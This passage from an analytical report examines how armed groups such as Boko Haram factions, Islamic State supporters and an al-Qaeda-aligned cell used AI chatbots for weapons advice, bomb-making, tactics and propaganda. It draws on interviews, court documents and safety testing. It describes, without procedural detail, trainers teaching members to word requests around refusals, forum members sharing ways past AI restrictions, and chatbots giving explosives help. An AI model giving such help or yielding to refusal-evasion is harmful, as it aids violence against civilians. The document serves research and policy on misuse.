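The companies' priorities have a reasonable defence. A risk framework mainly helps a developer decide whether a new model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. Advice on a conventional attack is already available from older models, open-weight models and the web, so holding back one new model would deny an attacker very little. Holding back a model would matter much more if it made a biological weapon feasible for the first time. GAO's finding that the information wasn't new supports this defence, while its finding about speed supports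 Heath's view that AI is a force multiplier for terrorist groups. Heath acknowledges that some terrorism scholars consider the risk overstated and terrorists' use of AI still experimental, and thinks this debate partly explains why the gaps remain.

Heath proposes regular tests focused on terrorism, a system for companies and governments to share signs of misuse, and permanent staff working on terrorism at bodies such as AISI and CAISI. Sharing signs of misuse would address a gap, because the technology industry's shared database identifies known terrorist images and videos but does not help one AI company recognise a user whom another has just banned. Heath has a professional stake in the proposal for regular tests, as a paid tester for OpenAI and Anthropic and the head of a startup that turns test results into governance advice.

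Adding a terrorism category to a company's framework might not by itself make its models safer. Anthropic has no such category, yet Claude ranked at or near the top in both tests of direct requests. Regular public testing would probably put more pressure on companies that did badly than a new category would, especially if testers were allowed to persist, as GAO's were.

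## What keeps armed groups and states from making use of AI

Armed groups can afford AI and can often get past its safeguards, yet by late 2025 they had done little with it. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, reviewed the public cases and found adoption largely ad hoc. Most of the AI material promoting Islamic State came from supporters, not official accounts. In 2024, supporters of its Afghan branch published bulletins in which an AI-generated newsreader claimed responsibility for attacks. The bulletins got a lot of attention, but the practice never became routine. Wells also found a few cases of people acting alone who used AI to prepare violence, but it didn't seem to give them anything they couldn't easily have got elsewhere.

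The limits on armed groups' use of AI come more from how organisations adopt new tools, which state militaries also find difficult. The cost of compute doesn't explain these limits.

### Cost and organisational change

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, developed adoption-capacity theory to explain why some forces take up a military innovation and others don't. According to FPRI's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a summary of Horowitz's book, an adopter needs the money to buy or build the technology and the capacity to change how it recruits, trains and operates. Horowitz calls the money "financial intensity" and the capacity to change "organisational capital". Expensive innovations favour rich adopters, while organisations without settled habits have an advantage when an innovation is cheap but requires upheaval.

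Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* gives suicide bombing as an example of a cheap innovation that requires major organisational change. It cites an estimate of about $150 for the hardware, but reorganising the group is much harder than buying it. The group has to recruit differently, drop the usual training in avoiding capture, persuade people to kill themselves, and accept the loss of members it may have spent years training.

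Horowitz started with 823 groups in a terrorism database and analysed the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. Young, religiously motivated groups were the most likely to adopt suicide bombing. Horowitz's model gave them a probability of 50% to 60% in their first five years, 27% by year 15 and 15% by year 22. In other words, the odds fell by about a tenth with each year of age:

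odds after n more years ≈ odds now × 0.90ⁿ

A probability of 27% corresponds to odds of 0.37. Seven years later the odds are 0.37 × 0.90⁷, or about 0.18, a probability of 15%. For non-religious groups the probability never exceeded 7.5%, and age made no significant difference.

Groups with strong links to al-Qaeda were also more likely to adopt suicide bombing. Al-Qaeda itself had money, weapons and willing members but lacked experience, so before it bombed two US embassies in 1998, Osama bin Laden sent commanders to study with Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, despite their religious differences. Among older groups, the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted suicide bombing, the Palestine Liberation Organization did so only after about two decades, and Colombia's FARC reportedly tried and failed.

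Horowitz measured each group's age from its founding to 2006, not to the date when it adopted or rejected suicide attacks. Hezbollah counts as 24 years old, even though it carried out its first suicide attack in the year it was founded. The pattern may therefore reflect when groups were founded as much as how rigid they had become.

Gilli and Gilli (2014), in *The spread of military innovations*, reanalysed the case to correct problems in the research design and found that it no longer supported the theory. Groups were more likely to use suicide attacks if they were fighting states with very strong conventional forces, so need seemed to matter more than organisation. Horowitz replied, and Gilli and Gilli (2015) continued the debate in *Authors' Response*.

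If Horowitz is right, groups that make little use of AI are probably finding it hard to change, whereas if Gilli and Gilli are right, they may have no pressing problem that AI would solve.

### What violent groups look for in a technology

Audrey Kurth Cronin's *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* contrasts closed technological revolutions with open ones. Nuclear weapons belonged to a closed revolution, in which states could limit access because the technology was secret, expensive and hard to develop. Dynamite belonged to an open one, as do today's digital tools, which spread through ordinary commerce to professionals, hobbyists and consumers. Cronin argues that small groups can now do three things that used to take a national army: mobilise people, project power over a distance and make complex systems work together. Using a frontier model is open in Cronin's sense, although training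 one is closed.

Cronin has also described the technologies that violent groups tend to adopt, which Broekaert and Clarke summarise in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* as cheap, easy to get, simple to use, portable, easy to conceal and sold off the shelf. They also tend to belong to a cluster of new technologies that reinforce one another. A chatbot on a phone fits this description almost perfectly.

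Terrorism scholars have since combined Cronin's criteria with an older list by the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman, and reduced both to three factors:

- Capability is what the technology can do for the group.
- Availability is how easily the group can make use of it.
- Effect is what the technology achieves, both physically and in the minds of the people the group wants to frighten or win over.

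By this standard, generative AI is highly available but offers less in the other two respects. It speeds up propaganda and research on targets, but there is little evidence that it has given terrorists new methods of attack. More propaganda doesn't necessarily bring in more recruits, because people ignore or resist most of what they see online, and everybody else can now produce more content too. The same scholars conclude that the risk is often overstated, and that spending money and attention on hypothetical catastrophes leaves less for other counter-terrorism work. They cite cyberterrorism as a precedent. President Obama warned about it in 2009, but nobody has yet confidently traced a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

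This is persuasive about propaganda but less so about planning. It treats faster research as only a gain in efficiency, although the platforms GAO tested took hours to do work that would otherwise take weeks or months. Nobody has tested either of the original lists against what groups actually adopt.

CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from a Washington think tank, adds that terrorist groups are usually conservative about technology. A failed experiment can get members killed, expose a network or embarrass the organisation, and repeated testing gives the authorities more chances to notice. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, so a group has to weigh any new tool against methods it knows will work. CSIS expects groups to adopt AI that is already common in ordinary software, and expects the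 effects to build up gradually. It also says one of AI's greatest benefits to these groups is letting people with little training do work that once required experts.

### Data and judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay explain why a good AI system may still be of limited use to the organisation that owns it. Their *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction here means filling in missing information, such as identifying the object in a photograph. Judgement means deciding what matters. In an example from The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a machine can predict rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella.

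When bread gets cheaper, people want more butter. In the same way, Goldfarb and Lindsay argue, cheap prediction makes good data and sound judgement more valuable. They sort military tasks by whether both are available:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Automation works well, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
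| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

For an armed group, translating a statement is a task with plentiful data and a clear goal, while deciding whether an attack would turn a district against the group involves scarce data and an unclear goal. Since 2020, general-purpose models have reduced a group's need to collect its own data, because they are already trained on enormous amounts of text. But a model still lacks information about which local leaders are wavering, and it can't determine how many civilian deaths the group's supporters will tolerate. Brenner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, similarly expects newer systems to improve planning and short-term forecasts but not to be reliable for judgement.

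In the 2026 US war with Iran, AI made prediction easier without a matching gain in results. According to an official cited in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), image recognition raised the number of targets that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. The US military hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, but Steckler found that this had not led to strategic success.

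Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021), in *Prediction and Judgment*, also expect opponents to respond. If an army's AI becomes good at solving one problem, a clever enemy will present it with a different one. Armed groups have long experience of adapting this way, and have responded to drones and mass surveillance by dispersing and changing how they communicate. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to increase uncertainty and organisational friction in war, and to make people more important in it.

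### Barriers that armies and armed groups share

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, identifies eight kinds of barriers to the US military's use of AI, including technical problems, culture, testing and human oversight. Armed groups face many of the same barriers in a different form.

Armed groups and states both need skilled people to make use of AI. The Pentagon lost about 8% of its civilian workforce in 2025, along with specialist knowledge. Armed groups lose people to air strikes and arrests. Towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse, mainly because so many of its engineers had been killed, according to Broekaert and Clarke. AI can make up for some missing expertise, but a group still needs someone who can tell when the model is wrong.

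Even the richest military struggles to organise its data. In 2024 the manager of a US Army AI programme said the Army's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. An armed group has much less data, and keeping orderly records of members and payments can be dangerous because they would be very useful to anyone who captured them. These problems are a serious obstacle to any system that has to learn from the group's own operations, though they hardly affect someone asking a chatbot for a translation.

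Poor or jammed connections can keep both states and armed groups from using AI. In Ukraine, jamming cuts the link between drones and their pilots, and a growing number of drones now trail a fibre-optic cable instead. Armed groups often operate where there is little internet. Statista put internet use in 2025 at 13% of the population in Chad and below 20% in Mozambique, two countries with serious insurgencies. Satellite internet or a downloaded model can get round this, but a group that depends on a single terminal can't give every unit an AI adviser.

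Commanders also have to trust the system. During fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, a US warship captain postponed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. An armed group has the same reason to worry and fewer people who can check a technical answer, but it may be more willing to accept errors. Broekaert and Clarke quote the researcher Brian Fishman, who argues that groups willing to accept imprecise targeting can make do with weaker open models.

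Training takes longer as systems become more complicated. Ukrainian soldiers say a pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective with a small attack drone. The US Army's new drone course lasts three weeks. Learning to use a chatbot takes far less time, but armed groups' instruction is often poor. In 2025 Islamic State's Afghan branch published two guides to AI in its magazine, *Voice of Khorasan*. Broekaert and Clarke found that the guides, whose suggestions included asking a chatbot for ideas for a modest-fashion business, showed a shallow understanding of the technology.

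Leaders can block changes or persist with the wrong ones. For about a decade, the US Army tried to pair Apache helicopters with an ageing drone called the Shadow. Senior officers saw drones as helpers for pilots and didn't consider how drones might change the way the Army fought. Some units eventually left their Shadows behind when they deployed. The Army still named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the programme. Armed groups have habits and rivalries too, but a small one can abandon a bad idea without upsetting manufacturers, legislators or several layers of command.

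### Rules that groups escape and risks that weigh more on them

An armed group needs no tender, budget vote or legal review before it uses a new tool. US pilots have waited from five minutes to an hour for permission to fire, depending on the war and the rules in force, while a group that ignores the law of war doesn't wait for lawyers.

States can remove some of these delays when they have to. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve a new drone or similar system, but the process can now take as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it." The Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* argues that constraints forced Russia to make choices that worked better on the battlefield than those Western militaries made with more freedom. But the argument doesn't extend to simple shortages of inputs, which many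 armed groups face.

Without enough testing, a system's faults may only appear in use. The Replicator programme, which the Pentagon launched in 2023 to field cheap autonomous weapons quickly, relied heavily on a drone that had performed poorly in Ukraine because early tests hadn't prepared it for heavy jamming. An army can absorb such a failure, but a small group that discovers a fault during an operation may lose its best people.

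The need for secrecy limits armed groups far more than states. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro has argued that members of terrorist organisations have to communicate to work efficiently, but each message gives the authorities another chance to find them. Hosted chatbots add to that risk. On an Islamic State chat server, one supporter recommended models that run on a user's own computer because AI companies "may report you to the feds".

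Broekaert and Clarke suggest that a private chatbot could ease Shapiro's dilemma, since a member could get advice without contacting another person. That is plausible for an individual with a decent computer, but a chatbot helps an organisation less, because the organisation still has to tell its members what it has decided.

The last column of this table is a rough judgement of which side each barrier holds back more.

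| Barrier | State military | Armed group | Held back more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | Staff cuts and competition for talent | Few experts, whom arrests and deaths can remove | Group |
| Data | Plentiful but scattered and badly labelled | Scarce, and dangerous to keep | Group, though not for chatbots |
| Connectivity | Jamming in combat | Poor coverage and fear of surveillance | Group |
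| Trust in answers | Doubts about untested systems | Few people able to check, but sometimes more tolerance of error | Similar |
| Training | Formal courses for very large numbers | Informal guides of uneven quality | Group, for complex systems |
| Leadership and doctrine | Careers and units built around older weapons | Depends on age, structure and ideology | Usually the state |
| Procurement, legal review and testing | Can take months or years | Few or no formal requirements | State |
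| Secrecy | Protects information and operations | Affects almost every contact and experiment | Group |

### Al-Qaeda and Islamic State

Ideology affects what a group thinks AI is for. Sara Harmouch, a terrorism researcher writing in Asia Times, compared writings by al-Qaeda, Islamic State, and their affiliates and supporters. Both movements use AI for propaganda, recruitment, security and planning. Islamic State's networks mostly treat it as a tool to master immediately. Parts of al-Qaeda's network also ask whether it changes the nature of war.

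Islamic State's supporters usually try a technology first, and its official media approve it later. This suits an organisation that rewarded quick, visible results because it wanted to hold and display a caliphate. But after an AI-generated news bulletin appeared in March 2024, supporters argued about whether they were allowed to use tools trained on the data of "disbelievers". In later videos they blurred the newsreader's face, apparently to respect a religious ban on creating lifelike beings.

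In June 2025 *Voice of Khorasan* called AI a religious duty for every Muslim. The publisher soon withdrew that label, reportedly because other jihadist groups had ridiculed it, but left the practical advice in place. Broekaert and Clarke used a detection tool to check one passage urging readers to adopt AI, and the tool classified it as entirely AI-generated.

Al-Qaeda has traditionally been more patient and sees itself as fighting a war of attrition, in which willpower and endurance can defeat an enemy with better technology. In 2025 the Anaziat Foundation, a media outlet that supports al-Qaeda, published six instalments of translated Western writing on AI, cyberwar and technological change. A recurring question in the series was whether machines can replace human will and judgement. Al-Qaeda's supporters have also warned that deepfakes could be used to infiltrate their online discussions,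 and some argue that relying on AI for religious research shows ignorance.

This caution hasn't kept the movement from using AI. An al-Qaeda-linked group published a chatbot guide in 2024, and a UN report said al-Shabaab had used AI to translate its messages. Harmouch's evidence comes largely from what the movements publish, which may differ from what their members do in private. For example, a local commander who needs a document translated probably won't consult those publications before using AI.

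### Does AI spread as the theory predicts?

By Horowitz's criteria, chatbots should spread quickly because they are cheap and one person can use them without reorganising anything. Autonomous weapons and systems that need a lot of data require new training, supply lines and methods of command, so they should spread slowly.

The US military fits this prediction well, having adopted chatbots quickly and autonomous weapons slowly. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its internal platform for AI models, 54 days after the order to create it. About six months later the platform had 1.7 million users, or more than 42% of the defence workforce, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026). The Pentagon's Replicator programme was supposed to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years but delivered hundreds.

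The GenAI.mil figures come from an employee of Google, one of the companies involved, and they measure use rather than results. Opening an account is much easier than changing how a unit works. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks argues that the Pentagon has removed many formal barriers to AI but still lacks the policies, workforce and infrastructure for broad adoption.

Armed groups fit the prediction less well, because their organised use of chatbots had not taken off by 2025, even though it should have if chatbots are cheap and easy to use. Wells considered three possible obstacles (lack of skills, effective countermeasures and hierarchical or ageing leadership) and compared terrorists with organised criminals, who face similar obstacles. Criminals had moved faster, using AI for fraud, fake identity documents and cybercrime, and some of the criminal organisations that adopted it were old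 and hierarchical. So none of the three obstacles fully explains why terrorists were slower.

Differences in need explain more of the gap between criminals' and insurgents' use of AI. A fraudster who writes more convincing messages can earn more the same week. An insurgency may gain little from better prose if it already has recruits and weapons and faces a weak army. Wells suggests that terrorists in the worst-affected parts of the world may already find conditions good enough. That supports Gilli and Gilli's emphasis on incentives, although criminals also have fewer ideological objections to new tools.

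Adoption may also be faster than it looks. Broekaert and Clarke found that Islamic State supporters used chatbots for translation, often without saying so. Researchers can spot a fake newsreader more easily than a well-translated statement or a private chatbot conversation about supplies. Wells expects terrorists to use AI more as it becomes part of everyday life, and contrasts it with cryptocurrency, which they adopted slowly, partly because few other people were using it. Interviews with Boko Haram members suggest that private use is already more common than public cases imply.

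Al-Qaeda had to send people to Hezbollah to learn suicide bombing, but a beginner can learn to use a chatbot by asking it. An isolated group is therefore at less of a disadvantage in learning the software than Horowitz's findings about links between groups would suggest, though this doesn't extend to the practical skills an attack may require.

The theory still seems to hold for more complex systems. Ukraine has strong incentives to automate and has cut its approval times drastically, but it still trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was recruiting more. An armed group without factories, training centres or a steady supply of data should find full autonomy even harder to achieve.

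Agents require more organisation than chatbots but less than autonomous weapons, especially if a programmer has to connect them to other software and watch for errors. But GenAI.mil's users have already built 100,000 custom agents with tools that need little or no programming. If companies make agents that untrained people can run, armed groups will need to reorganise less to use them. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, argues that once AI ideas spread freely, advantage depends on compute, talent and the capacity to adopt AI quickly. Easier agents would reduce the need for talent and reorganisation, so compute would account for more of the difference between well-funded and poor users.

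## What Boko Haram and other groups have done with AI

*God has helped us, and so will AI* (July 2026), a study by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy, describes how two factions of the Nigerian insurgency Boko Haram consulted chatbots about weapons, bombs and tactics, and set up special units to do it. The study draws on what former fighters told Juelich, whereas the belief that armed groups have taken up AI slowly, and mostly for propaganda, rests largely on what the groups and their supporters post online.

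Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), the larger faction in the study's account of outside training, belongs to Islamic State's global network. Its rival is usually called JAS. The conflict involving Boko Haram has killed about 43,000 people and displaced some 3.1 million, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

### The interviewees and the years they describe

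Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-eastern Nigeria, as summarised in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024, according to ADF Magazine, a US military publication about African security.

Former insurgents rarely talk about this subject. In France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich said that almost a decade of work on the group had made the interviews possible, and that people still needed a lot of trust before they would open up. People reached this way aren't a random sample, so if a third of them describe some use of AI, that doesn't mean a third of the group's units used it.

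*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026. The accounts cover 2023 and 2024, with one former militant able to speak about 2025, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. The chatbots in those accounts were therefore much weaker than today's, and companies have changed their safeguards since.

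### Trainers, units and accounts

Foreigners introduced ISWAP's commanders to AI chatbots. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) describes a session in 2023 or 2024 at which dozens of members sat around a big screen while visitors they called "the white guys" showed them how to use the tools. One former commander saw OpenAI's logo there for the first time. The visitors were probably members of the Islamic State network.

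Former ISWAP members told Juelich that such sessions took place repeatedly between 2023 and 2025, and that one brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. The trainers supplied laptops, set up accounts, taught people how to word requests and deal with refusals, and continued to help remotely afterwards. Former JAS members said they had also received training, through different jihadist contacts.

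Both factions then created AI units staffed by engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers. ASIS International puts their size at five to 20 people. Dominican Republic Post's *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026), a republished Al Jazeera article, cites a former JAS commander who described a unit of 23 working in a solar-powered room. The units asked the chatbots questions, turned the answers into advice for commanders, trained other people, and managed paid subscriptions with several companies.

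Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools. They passed questions up to a commander or a member of the unit, who sent back an answer. In *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), a podcast discussion, Juelich explained that Boko Haram relies heavily on coercion and doesn't trust its foot soldiers, so it also restricts their phones and internet access. Having fewer users also means an intelligence agency has fewer messages to intercept, but the person with the problem waits longer for an answer.

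An armed group is less likely to lose its AI skills if it has a dedicated unit. Islamic State's Afghan branch lost access to its cryptocurrency when a few people were arrested, but a unit of 20 can keep working after losing its best member.

None of this took much computing power on the group's side, since ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were available as hosted chatbots. Juelich found that former members saw a shortage of technical expertise as their main limitation. They knew the models could do more for them if they had more people skilled at using them.

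### Before, during and after an attack

Former members described consulting AI at every stage of an operation. The simplest use was identifying and maintaining captured weapons. Boko Haram takes much of its equipment from the Nigerian army, and fighters often didn't recognise what they had seized. They used to ask contacts in the Islamic State network and wait for a reply or a visiting trainer. Later they brought the weapon back to camp, where a commander could get the same information much faster by asking a chatbot.

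About 10 of the 27 interviewees talked about using AI for work with explosives, according to Skai.gr's *ISIS και Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of the Al Jazeera article. They said it had made their bombs more powerful. Bomb-makers often kept a laptop beside them and went back to the chatbot when something went wrong. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one interviewee told Juelich. Much of the information was already in manuals or on the internet, so the main advantage was getting an answer that fitted the user's own problem.

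That confidence was only partly justified. Interviewees had noticed that chatbots sometimes make things up, and said they still had to think for themselves. They also said people had died experimenting with explosives after apparently following a chatbot's instructions. Juelich couldn't establish whether the instructions were wrong or the people had carried them out badly.

Units asked AI for advice on adjusting their tactics during operations, and afterwards asked it what had gone wrong. One former fighter recalled that the group had lost 60 of the 200 men it sent on an attack, and had learned with AI's help that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20. A smaller force would lose fewer people even if the advice had done nothing to improve how it fought. At the same 30% loss rate, a force of 20 would lose six. The anecdote doesn't show whether the 20 achieved as much as the 200.

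In the study's best-known example, fighters on motorcycles attacked a military base protected by a trench, couldn't get across and withdrew, according to The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*. A former ISWAP member told Juelich that the fighters had seen motorcycles jump in a film and used AI to learn how to do it. After repeated practice, they got across in the next attack.

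The fighters got the idea from a film and the skill from practice, so AI contributed only the explanation. They may have needed that explanation to succeed, or they may have worked it out anyway after more attempts. A safeguard could not easily have blocked the request, since a stunt rider might ask the same thing.

Some former members were also open to using mass-casualty weapons. The leadership had apparently discussed biological weapons, which seemed out of reach, and disagreed more about releasing one than about acquiring one. Neither faction has obtained chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and interviewees described only conventional uses of AI.

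### What the interviews can establish

All of this evidence comes from interviews with former members, who were recalling events from months or years earlier. A former commander might exaggerate to seem important, or blame foreigners and machines for things the group did itself. There are no chat records to show what anyone asked, which model they used, or whether its answers were right.

Some features of the testimony make it more credible. ISWAP and JAS are enemies, yet former members of both described training, AI units and restricted access. Commanders and specialists were well placed to know about this. Several details also reflect badly on the technology and the group, including the AI's made-up answers and the deaths in experiments with explosives. Someone inventing a story about an all-powerful machine would have less reason to include them.

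The study's strongest findings are therefore the organisational ones, because it is easier to remember correctly that a unit existed, who trained it and who could use the laptops than to judge how much the unit improved an attack.

Interviewees who described what happened with AI could only guess what would have happened without it, and there was no similar group without AI for comparison. HSToday notes that the study doesn't measure the size of the improvement or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

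Juelich's interviewees said the factions had experimented with drones for a long time, searched the internet and received help from abroad before AI gave them the specific answers they needed. AI may have solved a problem that nothing else had, but people also tend to credit the last thing they tried, even when most of the progress came earlier. Juelich acknowledges that it is hard to attribute a change in a group's strength to AI because so many other things affect it.

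Company records would be the most direct check because the companies might be able to match accounts to the places, dates and languages in the interviews. Juelich says members wrote mostly in English and Arabic. Investigators could examine a captured laptop. Nigerian army records could confirm whether an assault on a base failed at a trench and a later one succeeded. A second team could interview different defectors, ideally including some who never met Juelich's interviewees.

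Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, has proposed a centre where cleared officials and AI companies could combine this kind of information without exposing classified or commercial secrets. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), she called interviews like Juelich's imperfect on their own but potentially very valuable alongside other intelligence.

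### How companies and other researchers responded

Google disputed the findings most directly. It told The New York Times that its technical experts had reviewed the work and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". Google didn't identify those responses in its statement and hasn't explained how it would have found the group's conversations, so the experts may not have examined what Gemini told Boko Haram. Their assessment would be a serious objection if they had. An expert may also underrate an answer that was useful to someone who already had the materials and some experience.

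Juelich had briefed Google and Anthropic before publication. OpenAI and Anthropic answered mainly by describing their safeguards. OpenAI said it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with the police. Anthropic described automated safeguards and teams that investigate threats, and said no company could deal with the problem alone.

Companies also pointed out that their safeguards had improved since the period Juelich studied. The interviews are therefore limited evidence about current products, though GAO's testers still obtained attack plans from four leading platforms in April 2026. Juelich replied that safeguards vary between companies, so a group refused by one goes to another. Juelich wants minimum standards for all providers, and tests that imitate a trained organisation whose members share what they learn.

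Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what he had begun to find in his own research. Tricia Bacon of American University, who studies al-Shabaab and Islamic State's Afghan branch, accepted Juelich's findings but thought the change was mostly incremental. Bacon guessed at improvements of 5% to 10%, perhaps 20%, in some activities of some groups, though these figures are impressions, not measurements. Juelich largely agreed about the present but expects small gains to add up until a group can solve a problem it previously couldn't.

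### The Red Fort explosion

The clearest case outside Nigeria is the deadly explosion at Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion. According to Small Wars Journal, an Indian charge sheet also says that a member of the cell asked AI questions.

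A charge sheet is more credible than an anonymous briefing because prosecutors have to defend it in court, but it is still an accusation, and a court may reject parts of it. Tech Against Terrorism may have relied on the same Indian investigation, so its account shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

The cell also had skilled members, including radicalised medical professionals, one of whom drove the vehicle that exploded. One of the accused later showed government bomb-disposal experts, in a controlled simulation, that he could build a working device. This is good evidence that he had the skill, but not of where he got it. The charge sheet describes repeated experiments, so the cell still had to learn by practice after any advice it received.

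The Delhi case extends the evidence beyond Boko Haram. The cell had a different allegiance, was far smaller and operated in the capital of a functioning state. It apparently did not need a 20-person unit because its members were educated enough to ask their own questions.

### Guides, workshops and less certain cases

BISI's *ISIS's Adoption of Generative AI Tools* describes a guide, separate from those in *Voice of Khorasan*, that is linked to Islamic State and attributed to an outlet called QEF. It warned readers about the personal data that AI services collect. Published guides are good evidence of what a movement wants its supporters to know, but poor evidence that anyone followed the advice.

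Fortune (2025) reported in December that US lawmakers had also heard that Islamic State and al-Qaeda had held AI workshops. The claim, reported seven months before Juelich's study, fits the accounts from Nigeria, but it lacked the detail outsiders would need to check it. In the same article, Marcus Fowler, a former CIA officer who runs a cybersecurity firm, said such groups still regarded the more sophisticated uses of AI as "aspirational". His remark is consistent with Juelich's study, because asking a chatbot how to service a captured weapon isn't a sophisticated use of AI.

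Researchers from Tech Against Terrorism saw similar teaching in a technical forum for Islamic State supporters that they got into. Its members were exchanging advice on using AI and getting past its restrictions. The researchers could read what members wrote at the time instead of relying on interviews, but supporters on a forum may have no connection with a fighting unit.

Al-Shabaab seems to lag behind Boko Haram in using AI, despite its large income. Bacon, who had recently visited Mogadishu, offered two explanations. Heavy US air strikes have made the group restrict phone and internet use, because signals can reveal its members' positions. It is also busy spreading drone skills that some members learned from the Houthis in Yemen, and any organisation finds it hard to absorb two new technologies at once. The Somali government has gained from AI, with cameras that track vehicles in the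 capital and software that will monitor Somali-language social media. Bacon acknowledged not knowing about all of al-Shabaab's activities and was not confident that it would continue to lag.

There is less evidence about the Houthis, Hezbollah and Hamas. The Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI), which monitors extremist media, lists all three among groups that have experimented with language models, according to a summary republished by United with Israel, an advocacy website. The summary covers many groups together and includes attackers who acted alone, so it doesn't establish what any one of the three did. Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. This is stronger evidence of what people did, because the company could see the conversations, but the users' location doesn't establish that they were Houthis.

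Cartels are also hard to classify, because a cartel could use AI heavily in its business without using it in its armed violence. Wells's comparison suggests that organised criminals took up AI sooner than terrorists did, but for fraud, forged documents and hacking.

| Group or users | Reported use | Kind of source | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISWAP and JAS | Training, AI units, advice before, during and after attacks | Interviews with 27 former members | Fairly strong on organisation, weak on results |
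| Cell behind the Red Fort explosion | Questions about bomb-making | Charge sheet and a non-profit's finding | Fairly strong on use, weak on its importance |
| Islamic State supporters online | Exchanging advice on AI | Direct observation by researchers | Strong on the exchange, weak on links to attacks |
| Islamic State and al-Qaeda | Workshops | Claim made to US lawmakers | Moderate, and supported by the Nigerian interviews |
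| Al-Shabaab | Little clear operational use | Expert's assessment after fieldwork | Moderate, with little view inside the group |
| Users in Yemen | Failed attempt to build missiles | Company disclosure | Fairly strong on the attempt, weak on group membership |
| Houthis, Hezbollah and Hamas | Unspecified experiments | Monitoring group's report, republished by an advocacy site | Weak |

Individual plots also suggest that operational use is growing. *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) cites Broekaert and Webber's finding that documented terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly in 2025. People used the tools for research, planning and step-by-step guidance. Some of the increase may come from better detection, because investigators are more likely to find AI use once they routinely search suspects' chat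 histories.

### Propaganda

Propaganda is the easiest use to document because it is published openly. Islamic State's supporters have used AI for synthetic newsreaders and translations, and MEMRI also reports posters, music videos and audio versions of written texts. ActiveFence's *AI Through the Lens of ISIS* names several pro-Islamic State outlets that use AI images or translations, including one that publishes in English and one aimed at Central Asia. ActiveFence sells services for detecting harmful content, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but readers can see much of the material themselves. One outlet published an AI-generated image illustrating bomb-making alongside a detailed article, which makes it hard to separate propaganda from practical help.

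A group gains less from AI if its media are already good. Al-Shabaab has an experienced media operation that publishes in Somali, Swahili, Arabic and English, and Bacon saw little need for AI to change it. Islamic State's Afghan branch wants to reach new audiences, so it has used AI more often to produce material in new languages.

Juelich thinks armed groups have been slower than expected to adopt AI in their official propaganda, and that unofficial outlets and online supporters are well ahead of them. The most worrying possibility is automated messaging tailored to people whose personal circumstances make them susceptible to recruitment. So far, groups appear to do this far less than the technology allows. It is also one of the few propaganda uses for which compute might matter.

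### An exceptional case or a sign of wider use

Juelich's interviews indicate that armed groups use AI for more than propaganda. Interviewees may have exaggerated the benefits, but people in two rival factions recalled units whose job was to answer operational questions. Adoption was also quick. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and foreign trainers were teaching ISWAP commanders to use chatbots in 2023.

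The study doesn't show that most armed groups work this way. ISWAP had advantages that many lack, including territory where 50 people could gather around a screen and a global network willing to send instructors. Boko Haram is also known for adapting quickly. The contrast with al-Shabaab suggests that air strikes and competing priorities can delay adoption even in a richer organisation.

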